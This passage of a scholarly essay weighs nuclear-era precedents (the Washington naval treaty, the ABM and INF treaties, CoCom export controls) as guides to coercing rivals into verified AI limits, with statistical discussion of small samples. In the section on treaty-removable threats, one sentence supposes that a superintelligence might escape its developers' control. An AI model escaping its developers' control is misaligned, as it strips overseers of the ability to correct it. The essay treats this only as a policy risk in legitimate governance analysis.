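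Rapid AI progress affects some parts of the nuclear evidence more than others. A government can believe a threat within days, and sabotage can stop a training run in hours. The Soviet threats of August 1969 helped bring about talks with China within two months. Economic pressure, treaty drafting and inspection design have usually taken years. Sudden crises may therefore be a better guide to a fast AI race than sanctions are, but those crises seldom produced verified limits on a technology.

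### Whether urgency speeds up bargaining

Governments often negotiate slowly because delay does them little harm. When delay becomes dangerous for both sides, each has a reason to make concessions sooner, so an AI agreement may take less time than past agreements did.

Events after the Cuban missile crisis support this argument. The superpowers agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963, eight months after the crisis. In July they settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, after almost five years of on-and-off talks.

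But those negotiators were building on earlier work, and they saved time by leaving out underground tests, where they had disagreed about inspections. Urgency seems to have helped them finish the parts that were nearly ready and drop the rest. In an AI negotiation, the difficult part would probably be inspecting data centres, for which there is no agreed method yet.

Daley recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists begin testing monitoring methods together in short cycles, before they negotiate. Experts spent two decades on test-ban verification, which shows that such work can come before a political agreement but can take a long time without urgency.

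Urgency can also divide the two sides. Daley notes that a state that expects to fall behind may welcome monitoring, while the leader may prefer to finish first if it thinks the advantage will last. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is also harder to reach when states can develop the technology quickly. Urgency would be more likely to help if both governments feared losing control of their AI more than they feared each other.

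### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Developers could measure the fall in compute requirements much better than outsiders can. They could train models of several sizes with the best methods from each of the past few years and compare how much compute each method needed to reach the same capability. This would test Ho and colleagues' assumption that large and small training runs gain equally. If the gains were smaller near the frontier, or slowed over the next few years, a compute threshold could last long enough to support a threat or a treaty. If they were sixfold or more at every size, a fixed threshold would be obsolete before most negotiations ended.

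Researchers could use the American rule of November 2026 to test whether denying chips still works, by comparing Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that mostly used Huawei's. If only the first group fell further behind in 2027, the loss of access to compute would be the likely cause. If both groups fell behind equally, the campaign against distillation might explain it, because it affects developers whatever chips they use. If neither did, the analogy with uranium that underlies the proposals for controlling chips would look much weaker.

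Neither result would show whether China would accept a limit in return for access. To find out, the United States would have to make an offer, such as restoring sales of a particular chip in return for inspections at a few large data centres, and keep its word if China accepted. If the two governments used the new AI safety channel to agree within months on which training runs to report to each other, that would be an early sign that the long timetables of nuclear diplomacy are a poor guide to AI.

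## What a small number of past agreements can show

Until the United States offers China access to chips in return for a verified limit on AI, researchers have to use older agreements to estimate whether pressure leads to such limits. Those agreements show that rivals sometimes accept limits on their weapons, but there are too few of them to show how often rivals would do so in a case as unusual as AI.

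### How often rivals have agreed

How common arms control looks depends on what one counts. Vaynman and Volpe count technologies, asking whether states ever agreed to limit each of 29. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts agreements, including those that winners imposed on losers. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps lists every agreement governments have proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), Nelson lists negotiations, including failed ones. The totals below for Kreps's list come from Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), which uses Kreps's data.

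| Unit | Period | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in a given period (Vaynman and Volpe) | 1520–2020 | 29 | Some agreement in 22 |
| Agreement (Vaynman) | Since 1713 | About 225 | All succeeded, by definition |
| Proposed agreement (Kreps) | Since 1945 | 48 | 29 entered into force |
| Negotiation (Nelson) | 1945–2010 | 42 | Successes and failures |

Vaynman and Volpe find some agreement in 76 percent of their cases, which makes arms control look normal. But they count a case as having an agreement if it produced even one at any time. Their maritime vessels case runs from 1869 to 2020, and much of the evidence for it comes from the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had collapsed before the Second World War. In three of the 22 cases with agreements, the only agreements were terms that victors imposed on defeated powers. About ten of the other 19 involved inspections. The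 success rate is therefore 76 percent if every agreement counts, 66 percent without the imposed terms, and about 34 percent if inspections are also required.

One treaty can also account for several successes. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, so a single negotiation produced an agreement in four of the 29 cases.

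Coe and Vaynman, however, call arms control "exceedingly rare". They are thinking of all the times rivals could have agreed to limit their weapons and did not. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, which describes data on confidence-building measures between hostile states, lists 125 strategic rivalries since 1939, totaling 5,959 years. Even if all of Vaynman's 225 agreements had come from these rivalries, there would be only about one for every 26 years of rivalry. The true rate is probably lower, because her list starts more than two centuries earlier. But the comparison is rough, since a treaty with many members can cover many rivalries at once.

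The rate has also risen. Coe and Vaynman note that states made most of their agreements in the second half of the twentieth century. They suggest that satellites and intercepted electronic communications helped by making it easier to check on a rival without its cooperation. An average over three centuries would therefore understate how often modern rivals agree. Whether the higher recent rate is a better guide to AI depends on whether states can observe AI projects as well as they could observe missiles.

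Sixty percent of the agreements on Kreps's list succeeded, but the list includes only agreements that governments had proposed. Entry into force is also an imperfect measure of success. The United States never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979, yet Presidents Carter and Reagan both agreed to stay within its limits. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

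Any success rate calculated from Nelson's list of negotiations depends on where one negotiation ends and another begins. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to eliminate nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan would not give up his missile defence programme. The summit had arguably laid the foundation for the INF Treaty, which they signed a year later. Talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe also failed, but follow-on talks produced a treaty in 1990. Someone could count these as two failures and two successes, for a success rate of 50 percent, or as two long negotiations that both succeeded, for a rate of 100 percent.

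These figures are at best estimates of how often rivals agree under all kinds of conditions. Finding out whether threats help would require comparing similar rivals with and without threats, which leaves even fewer cases.

### Five technologies without a verified agreement

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their dead zone, which contains five of their cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft after 1970. None produced a verified agreement. The simplest estimate of the success rate is therefore zero, but five failures could easily occur even if the true rate were much higher.

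If each case has a chance *p* of producing a verified agreement, the chance of five failures is (1 − *p*)^5. With *p* at 20 percent, five failures would happen about a third of the time. A common convention is to rule out only those values of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that survives is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45 percent

The five failures alone are compatible with a chance of up to about 45 percent, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit, that the next dead-zone technology will get a verified agreement. It would take 29 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 10 percent, and 59 to bring it down to 5 percent.

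Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI rests more on the history of individual negotiations than on the number of failures. The records of the anti-satellite talks support the theory better than another failure with no known cause would, because officials in those talks explained why they could not accept inspections.

At least one of the five cases is hardly a test, because Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to limit motor vehicles. Without that case, the upper limit rises to 53 percent.

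The calculation also assumes that the five cases are independent, like coin tosses, but the same states, decades and officials recur. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated the talks on both space and biological weapons, and all five periods overlap after 2006. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz rejected Soviet proposals on anti-satellite weapons because of verification problems, and in 1988 he was weighing how intrusive inspections should be in another arms treaty. An official's caution, or worsening relations between the superpowers, could therefore cause several of the failures.

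Statisticians often allow for correlation between cases by calculating how many independent cases would carry the same information. If *n* cases have a correlation of ρ with one another, that number is roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The table applies this formula to the five cases, using invented values of ρ because nobody could measure the correlation reliably from so few.

| Correlation between cases (ρ) | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit on the success rate |
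|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Estimates from larger samples of nuclear cases are uncertain too. Miller counted 3 successes in 22 attempts to use sanctions to stop nuclear programmes already under way. Even if the cases are independent, the 95 percent interval for the success rate is about 3 to 35 percent.

A forecast about AI based on past outcomes needs a margin of error, even though Vaynman and Volpe set out to include every modern weapons technology. The margin would be unnecessary if we only wanted to know what happened, but a forecast treats past outcomes as evidence of an underlying tendency, and those outcomes could have been different if, say, another president had been in office.

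Small numbers are even more of a problem when measuring the effect of threats. Suppose historians found that a rival had made threats over two of the five dead-zone technologies, and that only those two produced verified agreements. There are ten ways to choose two cases out of five, so even this perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten. No result from five cases could meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

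Researchers have still looked for patterns in small sets of cases. Budlong and *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* both use qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each of several conditions was present and looks for combinations associated with success. Budlong covers the 29 agreements that entered into force, and the European study covers 22 cases since the First World War. Each uses four conditions, which can combine in 16 ways, so each combination has fewer than two cases on average.

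In the European study, limits on national forces were more likely to fail between great-power rivals, which is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. Budlong's most surprising result is that agreements without verification tended to last longer. Governments may leave out verification when they are giving up little, and such agreements have less reason to collapse, so the result does not show that inspections shorten treaties' lives. Budlong also measures how long agreements survive rather than whether states comply with them, and a treaty can survive for decades while a member cheats.

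A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. The INF Treaty shows that nuclear-armed rivals have accepted inspections of their missile factories, although we cannot estimate from it how often they would do so.

### Adjusting for a different kind of target

The average success rate of past threats also depends on whom governments chose to threaten. Suppose that threats produce a limit in 60 percent of cases when the target depends on the state making the threat, and in only 10 percent when it does not. If 70 percent of past targets were dependent, the overall success rate would be

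0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

These invented numbers show why an overall success rate can mislead. If every target were independent, like the United States and China, threats would succeed 10 percent of the time, even though they would be just as effective against each type of target as before.

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim give a general formula for this adjustment in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014). In slightly simplified notation, it is

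*Q*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | do(*X*), *z*) × *Q*(*z*)

Here *Y* is a negotiated limit, *X* is a threat and *z* is the type of target. *P* refers to the past cases and *Q* to the new setting. The formula multiplies each type's past success rate by that type's share of the new population, then adds up the results. The term do(*X*) means that someone makes the threat whatever the circumstances. This differs from observing threats, because governments may threaten the targets they expect to give in.

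The formula also gives the effect of a threat. Suppose that, without a threat, dependent states would accept limits 30 percent of the time and independent states 8 percent of the time. Threats would add 30 percentage points for dependent states and 2 for independent ones. The average effect across past cases would be about 22 points, but the effect on an independent rival like China would be 2.

All of this assumes that a threat has the same effect on a given type of target in both settings, so that an independent state in the nuclear record responds much as an independent state with advanced AI would. That is a strong assumption if "independent" covers both Iraq in the 1980s and China today. Narrower types would make the assumption more plausible, but each would contain fewer cases, which would make the estimates less precise. If the 10 percent figure came from one success in ten attempts,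 for example, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from less than 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

It also matters which characteristics define the types. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of an experiment in Los Angeles to New York. If the treatment works differently at different ages and New Yorkers are older, researchers should adjust for age. But suppose they have measured language skills, which merely vary with age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and differ only in language skills, adjusting for those skills would introduce an error. Adjusting for exports could cause a similar error here. States that sell a lot to the United States often depend on it in other ways too. If leaders give in because they need military protection, adjusting for exports would make China look easier to coerce than it is.

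In her book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make arms control more likely by making a rival less predictable. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. After the rival holds an election or changes leaders, the state may be only 50 percent sure, and a deal with close monitoring becomes worth the risk. The same uncertainty can lead friendlier states to replace an informal understanding with a written agreement.

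Political change in the target state could explain some successes that people credit to threats. Serious bargaining with Iran followed Rouhani's election as well as heavy sanctions. North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, three months after its leader, Kim Il-sung, died, though he had already offered Jimmy Carter a freeze. If threats work mainly at times of political change, an analyst would have to adjust for it as well as for dependence. But five yes-or-no characteristics would define 32 types of target, more than the number of sanctions cases on Miller's list.

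### When no past case is close enough

Reweighting requires at least a few past cases of the same type as the new one. An American or Chinese target would be a nuclear-armed peer whose private companies were developing a technology with uses throughout the economy. No past threat against a technology programme had a target with all of these features. China in 1969 was much weaker than the Soviet Union, Germany after the First World War had lost the war, and the chemical companies that admitted inspectors faced no threat of sabotage. In Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, all the weight would therefore fall on a type of case whose success rate nobody has observed.

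In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng distinguish interpolation, estimating something within the range of the data, from extrapolation, estimating something outside it. They plot past cases by their characteristics and find the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A question about a case outside that shape requires extrapolation.

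A case can lie outside the hull even if each of its characteristics has occurred before. The table gives invented success rates for threats against strong and weak targets, with government or private developers.

| | Government developers | Private developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak target | 60% | 50% |
| Strong target | 20% | Unknown |

On a graph, the three known combinations form a triangle, and the unknown one lies outside it. If private development always lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, the missing figure is 10 percent. If it always lowers the rate by a sixth, the figure is about 17 percent. It could be close to zero if a strong state could not control its companies, or above 20 percent if those companies lobbied for a compromise to protect their foreign sales. All of these answers fit the known figures perfectly, so choosing between them requires information beyond those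 figures.

King and Zeng found the same difficulty in a well-known study of United Nations peacekeeping after civil wars. They changed its statistical model slightly, letting the effect of peacekeeping vary with another characteristic of the conflict. The new model fitted the data about as well but gave very different predictions of what peacekeeping would have achieved elsewhere. The study's predictions had depended heavily on an assumption that researchers could not test with the data.

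Their argument leaves room for forecasts about AI, but it implies that forecasters should state which assumptions connect the past cases to the new one. A precise percentage from a model of nuclear coercion would mostly reflect the model's assumptions.

### What additional assumptions can provide

States reached some agreement on one of the five dead-zone technologies (20 percent) and on 21 of the other 24 (87.5 percent). Partial pooling, one way to handle such small groups, combines evidence from each group with evidence from related groups. This uses anything the groups may have in common without ignoring the obvious difference between them.

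A simple compromise is to add *m* imaginary cases to the dead zone, with the other zones' combined success rate of 87.5 percent. The estimate is then (1 + 0.875*m*)/(5 + *m*), which gives 39 percent with two imaginary cases, 54 percent with five and 74 percent with 20. When there are many groups, researchers can choose *m* by measuring how much the groups differ. Vaynman and Volpe have only four zones, with success rates of 100, 50, 100 and 20 percent, so their data provide little guidance on which *m* to choose.

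Partial pooling is even less informative if AI belongs to a group of its own. It then assumes that AI's success rate comes from the same distribution as the other groups' rates, and that we have no reason to expect it to be higher or lower. Most participants in the debate would reject that, including Horowitz and Kahn, who think AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Anyone with a reason to expect a difference can't treat the average of the other groups as a neutral starting point.

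Another approach is to give a range instead of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski has developed methods for calculating bounds, the highest and lowest values consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions. With no assumptions about unobserved cases, the success rate of threats against AI projects could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, which is accurate but not very useful.

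Suppose also that a nuclear-armed peer with private developers is no easier to coerce than the independent states in the earlier example. Threats would then succeed at most 10 percent of the time. If such rivals would agree to limits 5 percent of the time without threats, a threat could change the chance of a limit by anywhere from −5 to +5 percentage points. This range rules out a large benefit, but the threat could still either help or do harm.

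Even this modest assumption could be wrong. South Korea gave up its weapons programme without getting a similar limit on American weapons. The United States and China could each demand that the other accept the same limit on AI, which might make conceding easier for a peer than for a client. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

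Evidence about mechanisms can help show whether such assumptions are reasonable. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie describe a nutrition programme that advised mothers and gave their children extra food. It seemed to work in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had disappointing results. A likely reason is that many Bangladeshi mothers did not control the family's food, because their husbands did the shopping and their mothers-in-law decided who ate what. Cartwright and Hardie use the term "support factors" for the other conditions a cause needs to work.

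The American threat to South Korea also had support factors, since South Korea's president could cancel the work himself and the country had already joined a treaty. A threat against an AI project might have neither. Comparing support factors can show why a threat might fail, even with only one past case. But it cannot give a success rate, and it depends on having identified all the important factors.

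The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses a further difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know whether a mechanism works the same way in a new setting, we seem to need to study that setting so closely that we no longer need the old evidence. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism where the two settings are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. Researchers could compare how rats, mice and humans break down the poison without testing whether it causes cancer in people. The comparison suggested that rats were the better guide to its effects on humans.

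For AI, the stages most worth comparing are probably those involving companies and inspectors, because leaders may respond to fear similarly whatever the technology. Researchers could study both stages without threatening anyone by using the drills and monitoring trials described earlier.

But understanding each stage does not necessarily reveal a threat's overall effect, because a threat can help at one stage and do harm at another. Suppose that without a threat, a rival would slow its AI project 20 percent of the time and, once it had slowed, would accept a verified limit 40 percent of the time. The chance of both is 8 percent. Now suppose a threat raised the chance of a slowdown to 50 percent but made the rival so afraid of inspectors that it then accepted a limit only 10 percent of the time. The chance of both would fall to 5 percent, so the threat would produce fewer agreements even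 though it slowed more projects. If the chance of accepting a limit fell only to 20 percent, the chance of both would be 10 percent, and the threat would produce more agreements.

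## Which historical comparisons fit best

A threat's effects differ from stage to stage, so the most useful comparison for one stage may be a poor guide to the next. Choosing a single comparison for every stage, whether Iran, the Cold War or the spread of electricity, decides much of the answer in advance.

### One threat, many classes

An American threat against a Chinese AI project would belong to several classes: American threats, threats against nuclear powers, attempts to stop a technology programme, and disputes over goods with civilian uses. Threats in each class have succeeded at different rates, and nothing about the event determines which rate a forecaster should use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

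Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects all the main definitions of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, and not just the frequency definitions with which philosophers usually associate it. The exceptions are definitions that don't guide what a person should expect. A strategist who offers a personal estimate instead of a historical rate therefore still faces the problem. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that every probability depends on a description. A threat can have one chance of success given that the target is a nuclear power and another given that the target is a weapons programme, without contradiction, but anyone who has to act must still decide which to use.

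The classes "threats against nuclear powers" and "threats against technology programmes" overlap, but neither contains the other, so the traditional advice to use the narrowest class with reliable figures does not help much here.

Leaders often choose their comparisons less carefully than this. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that historical analogies shaped their judgement of what was at stake and what would work, and were not just used to justify the decision to others. Officials tended to pick cases that looked similar on the surface and to keep using them even after colleagues pointed out the differences. Korea, for example, resembled Vietnam because both were Asian countries divided between a communist north and an anti-communist south. George Ball, a senior diplomat, thought France's defeat in Vietnam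 in 1954 was a better guide, but he couldn't persuade the others.

President Lyndon Johnson also had in mind the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Johnson probably believed the comparison, since he was writing for himself. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him it was wrong.

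The name MAIM could lead readers to make a similar mistake because it sounds like MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel.

### Scoring the candidates

The table scores seven comparisons by their likeness to an American–Chinese rivalry over AI, from 0 (very different) to 2 (close). It uses five criteria:

- **Balance:** whether the rivals are near-equals with nuclear weapons.
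- **Developer:** whether private companies develop the technology on their own initiative.
- **Civilian value:** whether the technology has uses throughout the economy.
- **Visibility:** whether outsiders can see the facilities but not what they are for.
- **Speed:** whether the technology changes greatly within a year or two.

The last column records whether one side put pressure on the other to accept a limit.

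| Comparison | Balance | Developer | Civilian value | Visibility | Speed | Total | Pressure for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion of would-be nuclear states | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Explicit threats, sabotage and strikes |
| US–Soviet strategic arms control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Threats to deploy more weapons |
| Interwar naval limits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Threat to build more ships |
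| Biological weapons | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Little or none |
| Anti-satellite and cyber weapons | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Some, by developing rival weapons |
| Cold War export controls | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Denial, mostly without a demand |
| Electricity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | None |

These scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could change several by a point, but the gap between the four comparisons that score 7 or 8 and the three that score 4 or less is wide. Unfortunately, states have made the fewest threats over the technologies most like AI. When states pressed a rival hard to limit a technology, it was mostly military and controlled by governments.

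Choosing the cases with the most similarities to AI would therefore lead us to export controls or electricity, from which we can learn very little about whether a threat produces an agreement. A similarity also matters more for some links than for others. For example, the speed of technical change affects whether a treaty can keep up, but has less effect on whether a leader believes a threat.

In three cases from the low-scoring rows, a great power put pressure on a near-equal and a treaty followed. Historians disagree about how much the pressure contributed to each treaty.

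### The American fleet and the Washington treaty of 1922

In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers, enough to give the United States a navy to match Britain's. Most were still unfinished after the First World War. Japan planned eight of each type, and by 1921 it was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. Britain ordered four huge battlecruisers that year, although the war had left it deeply in debt.

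In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, half of them still under construction. He then listed the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty of February 1922 stopped most construction of such ships for ten years and set the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

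The United States threatened to finish its ships otherwise, and there is good evidence that the threat helped. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate and navy minister, had concluded that his country could not afford a race against American industry. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept six-tenths of the American tonnage while its delegates were still demanding seven-tenths. He therefore did not face the uncertainty that Sechser blames for many failed threats.

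As a concession, he also agreed that the United States would not fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan much safer close to home. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate such limits, cites the treaty as a deal that gave each side a different advantage.

The main rival explanation is political. Eric Edelman, a former American defence official, argues in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a think tank in Washington, that naval limits depended on a wider political settlement. The powers signed a separate treaty at the conference to reduce their rivalry over China. Many people also blamed the naval race between Britain and Germany for the First World War and wanted to avoid another. Edelman adds that the United States never built up to the levels the treaty allowed. Congress was already losing enthusiasm for the 1916 programme, so Hughes may have traded away ships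 Congress would not have paid to finish. But Japan could not count on that, so the threat may have worked even if the United States would not have carried it out.

Hughes's opening offer may have mattered as much as the threat. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that AI powers could try graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which one state makes a voluntary concession and encourages its rivals to match it. Hughes came close to this by listing American ships for scrapping first, though he would scrap them only if the others scrapped theirs.

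Navies kept competing under the Washington Naval Treaty by turning to cruisers, submarines and aircraft, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A limit on the size of AI training runs could similarly encourage developers to put more effort into improving models after the main training run.

### Missile defence and the agreements of 1972

In the mid-1960s the Johnson administration proposed limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. At a summit in 1967 Soviet Premier Kosygin objected that offensive missiles were the real problem, since defences saved lives. In June 1968 the Senate voted to fund an American system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to talk.

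President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites, in March 1969. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle. People who believe in "bargaining chips", weapons that a state builds partly to trade away, see this sequence as strong evidence, because the Soviet Union had resisted a limit until the United States started building a system that a limit could stop.

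*The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that Congress was limiting the American missile-defence programme too. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had wanted all 12 sites. By that autumn they doubted Congress would fund more than the two it had approved, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. Edelman attributes the 1972 agreements largely to the Vietnam War, which was draining American money and attention. On this view, the United States needed a limit at least as much as the Soviet Union did.

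Both accounts could be true, because Soviet leaders could not be sure what Congress would do next. The later negotiations are more informative. In 1971 Laird and Packard came to believe that Congress would fund four sites, and the United States demanded four for every Soviet one. It later reduced its demand to two for one. The Soviet Union kept insisting on equality, and the final treaty allowed each country two. The prospect of a larger American system may have helped bring about this limit, but it did not win the United States the advantage it sought. That is discouraging for any state that hopes to stop a rival's AI project while continuing its own.

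The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed research on new kinds of missile defence and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. American officials could therefore support it whether they wanted a permanent limit or were waiting for better technology and a friendlier Congress. The United States withdrew in 2002. A second agreement in 1972 froze the number of offensive missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries then added thousands of warheads.

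### NATO's missiles and the treaty of 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with the dual-track decision, under which it would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and the United States would offer to negotiate in the meantime. This is the clearest case of compellence among the three, because NATO made a demand, set a date and left the Soviet Union a way to avoid the deployment.

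The threat failed at first. Talks opened in 1981 but made little progress, and the Soviet delegation walked out when the first missiles arrived in November 1983. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspected each other's sites.

The case for pressure is strong. The treaty was close to a proposal Reagan made in 1981, when many people thought it too one-sided to be serious. One of the American missiles, the Pershing II, could hit the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and Gorbachev later compared it to a pistol held to his country's head. Gorbachev would have had much less reason to destroy more than 1,800 missiles if NATO had had none to give up.

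However, only one of the four Soviet leaders who faced NATO's threat made a deal. Edelman credits political change within the Soviet Union, which had eased the old dispute over Europe. Vaynman stresses uncertainty on both sides. When Reagan's advisers met with him in September 1987 to settle the remaining issues, they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted that a scandal and an election defeat had weakened Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped, because they made a closely monitored deal worth the risk.

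Gorbachev probably negotiated both to get NATO's missiles removed and to further his plans for reform. But eight years passed between NATO's threat to deploy the missiles and the INF Treaty, and he came to power more than halfway through that period. At the recent pace of progress, no threshold for AI training would stay meaningful for that long.

### Threats that a treaty can remove

In all three cases, the pressure came from weapons that the treaty could also limit. When the United States scrapped its half-built battleships or destroyed its Pershings in front of Soviet inspectors, the other side could see the threat disappear, which did much to solve the assurance dilemma.

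Sabotage is different, because a state cannot prove that it has given up all its hidden access to a rival's computers. The closest AI equivalent of NATO's decision would be for a state to announce that it will build a much larger AI project unless its rival accepts a limit on both states' projects. If the rival accepted, it could check that the data centre stood empty. But carrying out the threat would be dangerous, because a superintelligence might escape its developers' control, whereas the United States could scrap a battleship after launching it.

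These three cases are also a biased sample, since each is famous for ending in a treaty. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898, partly to make Britain more accommodating, but Britain built faster and drew closer to France and Russia. Germany and Britain never agreed on a limit to their fleets.

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) is unusual in comparing the superpower rivalry, which produced many arms talks, with the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and French navies, which produced none. It tests three explanations for the difference: how the rivals measured equal strength, how good their intelligence was, and whether they treated the arms competition as part of their wider relationship. Only the last explains much of the difference. Two cases cannot prove this, but they support Edelman's emphasis on politics. According to the study, threatening to add forces can still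 make agreement easier, as long as the deal also serves interests the rivals share.

### Denying technology to a peer

The closest precedent for the American chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep valuable technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. The members kept common lists of controlled arms, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools, and any member could block an exception to the controls.

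CoCom's export controls probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing. Soviet engineers spent years copying IBM machines that were already old by the time the copies appeared. But central planning would have held them back anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Companies also broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

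The United States also seems to have sabotaged some of the technology that the Soviet Union was trying to steal. In 1981 a Soviet intelligence officer gave France documents showing what his colleagues were looking for. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped plan the American response, later wrote that the CIA arranged for the Soviets to obtain faulty chips, turbines and factory plans. A popular story that this caused an enormous pipeline explosion in 1982 remains unproven. If Weiss's account is right, one nuclear power secretly sabotaged another's technology without starting a war, which gives some support to the lower steps of MAIM. But like Stuxnet, the operation depended on secrecy, so the United States could not use it to back up demands.

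CoCom's members tightened the controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and disbanded the organisation in 1994, after the Cold War. CoCom is useful evidence about delay but not about bargaining, because its members never made a standing offer to lift the controls in exchange for an arms limit.

Denial works less well when the technology is information. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export until around the end of the 1990s. Determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Weak versions made for export left security flaws that were still turning up in 2023. Denial has a better chance of working on AI chips, which are more like the machine tools CoCom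 restricted, than on trained models, which are more like encryption software.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or the computer. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* draws lessons for AI from cases that include nuclear arms control and armed forces' adoption of electricity. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly but slowly, and give the greatest advantage to countries with strong civilian industries.

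If AI follows the pattern of electricity, a rival's lead will not bring sudden dominance, and sabotaging one project will achieve little. The comparison is mainly a reason to doubt that states will need to make the threats in MAIM. We can learn almost nothing from it about what would happen if they did, because no state has tried to make a rival limit its electricity supply. Armies have bombed power stations, as Russia has in Ukraine, but they did so to weaken an enemy in wartime.

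The comparison with electricity depends heavily on how quickly AI advances. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If an intelligence recursion moved as quickly as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, that history would be a poor guide to how much warning a rival would have.

### Matching comparisons to links

#### Slowing a project

Coercion of would-be nuclear states is the best class of cases for judging whether threats slow a project, despite its low score for likeness to AI rivalry. It is the only class in which governments repeatedly threatened or attacked the feared programme itself and researchers could observe the results. Threats of sanctions discouraged some dependent states from starting a programme, but pressure seldom stopped a government that had already committed to one.

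Targets such as Iraq were weak and could not retaliate against the United States in the way that China could. Using CoCom, the Western system of export controls on the Soviet bloc, as the comparison avoids most of this problem but changes the conclusion little. Those controls probably delayed the Soviet Union in some fields but did not make it give up. American planning for action against China's nuclear program in 1963–64 supports a more pessimistic conclusion, because the United States never carried out an attack or made a clear threat.

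#### Bringing a rival to talks

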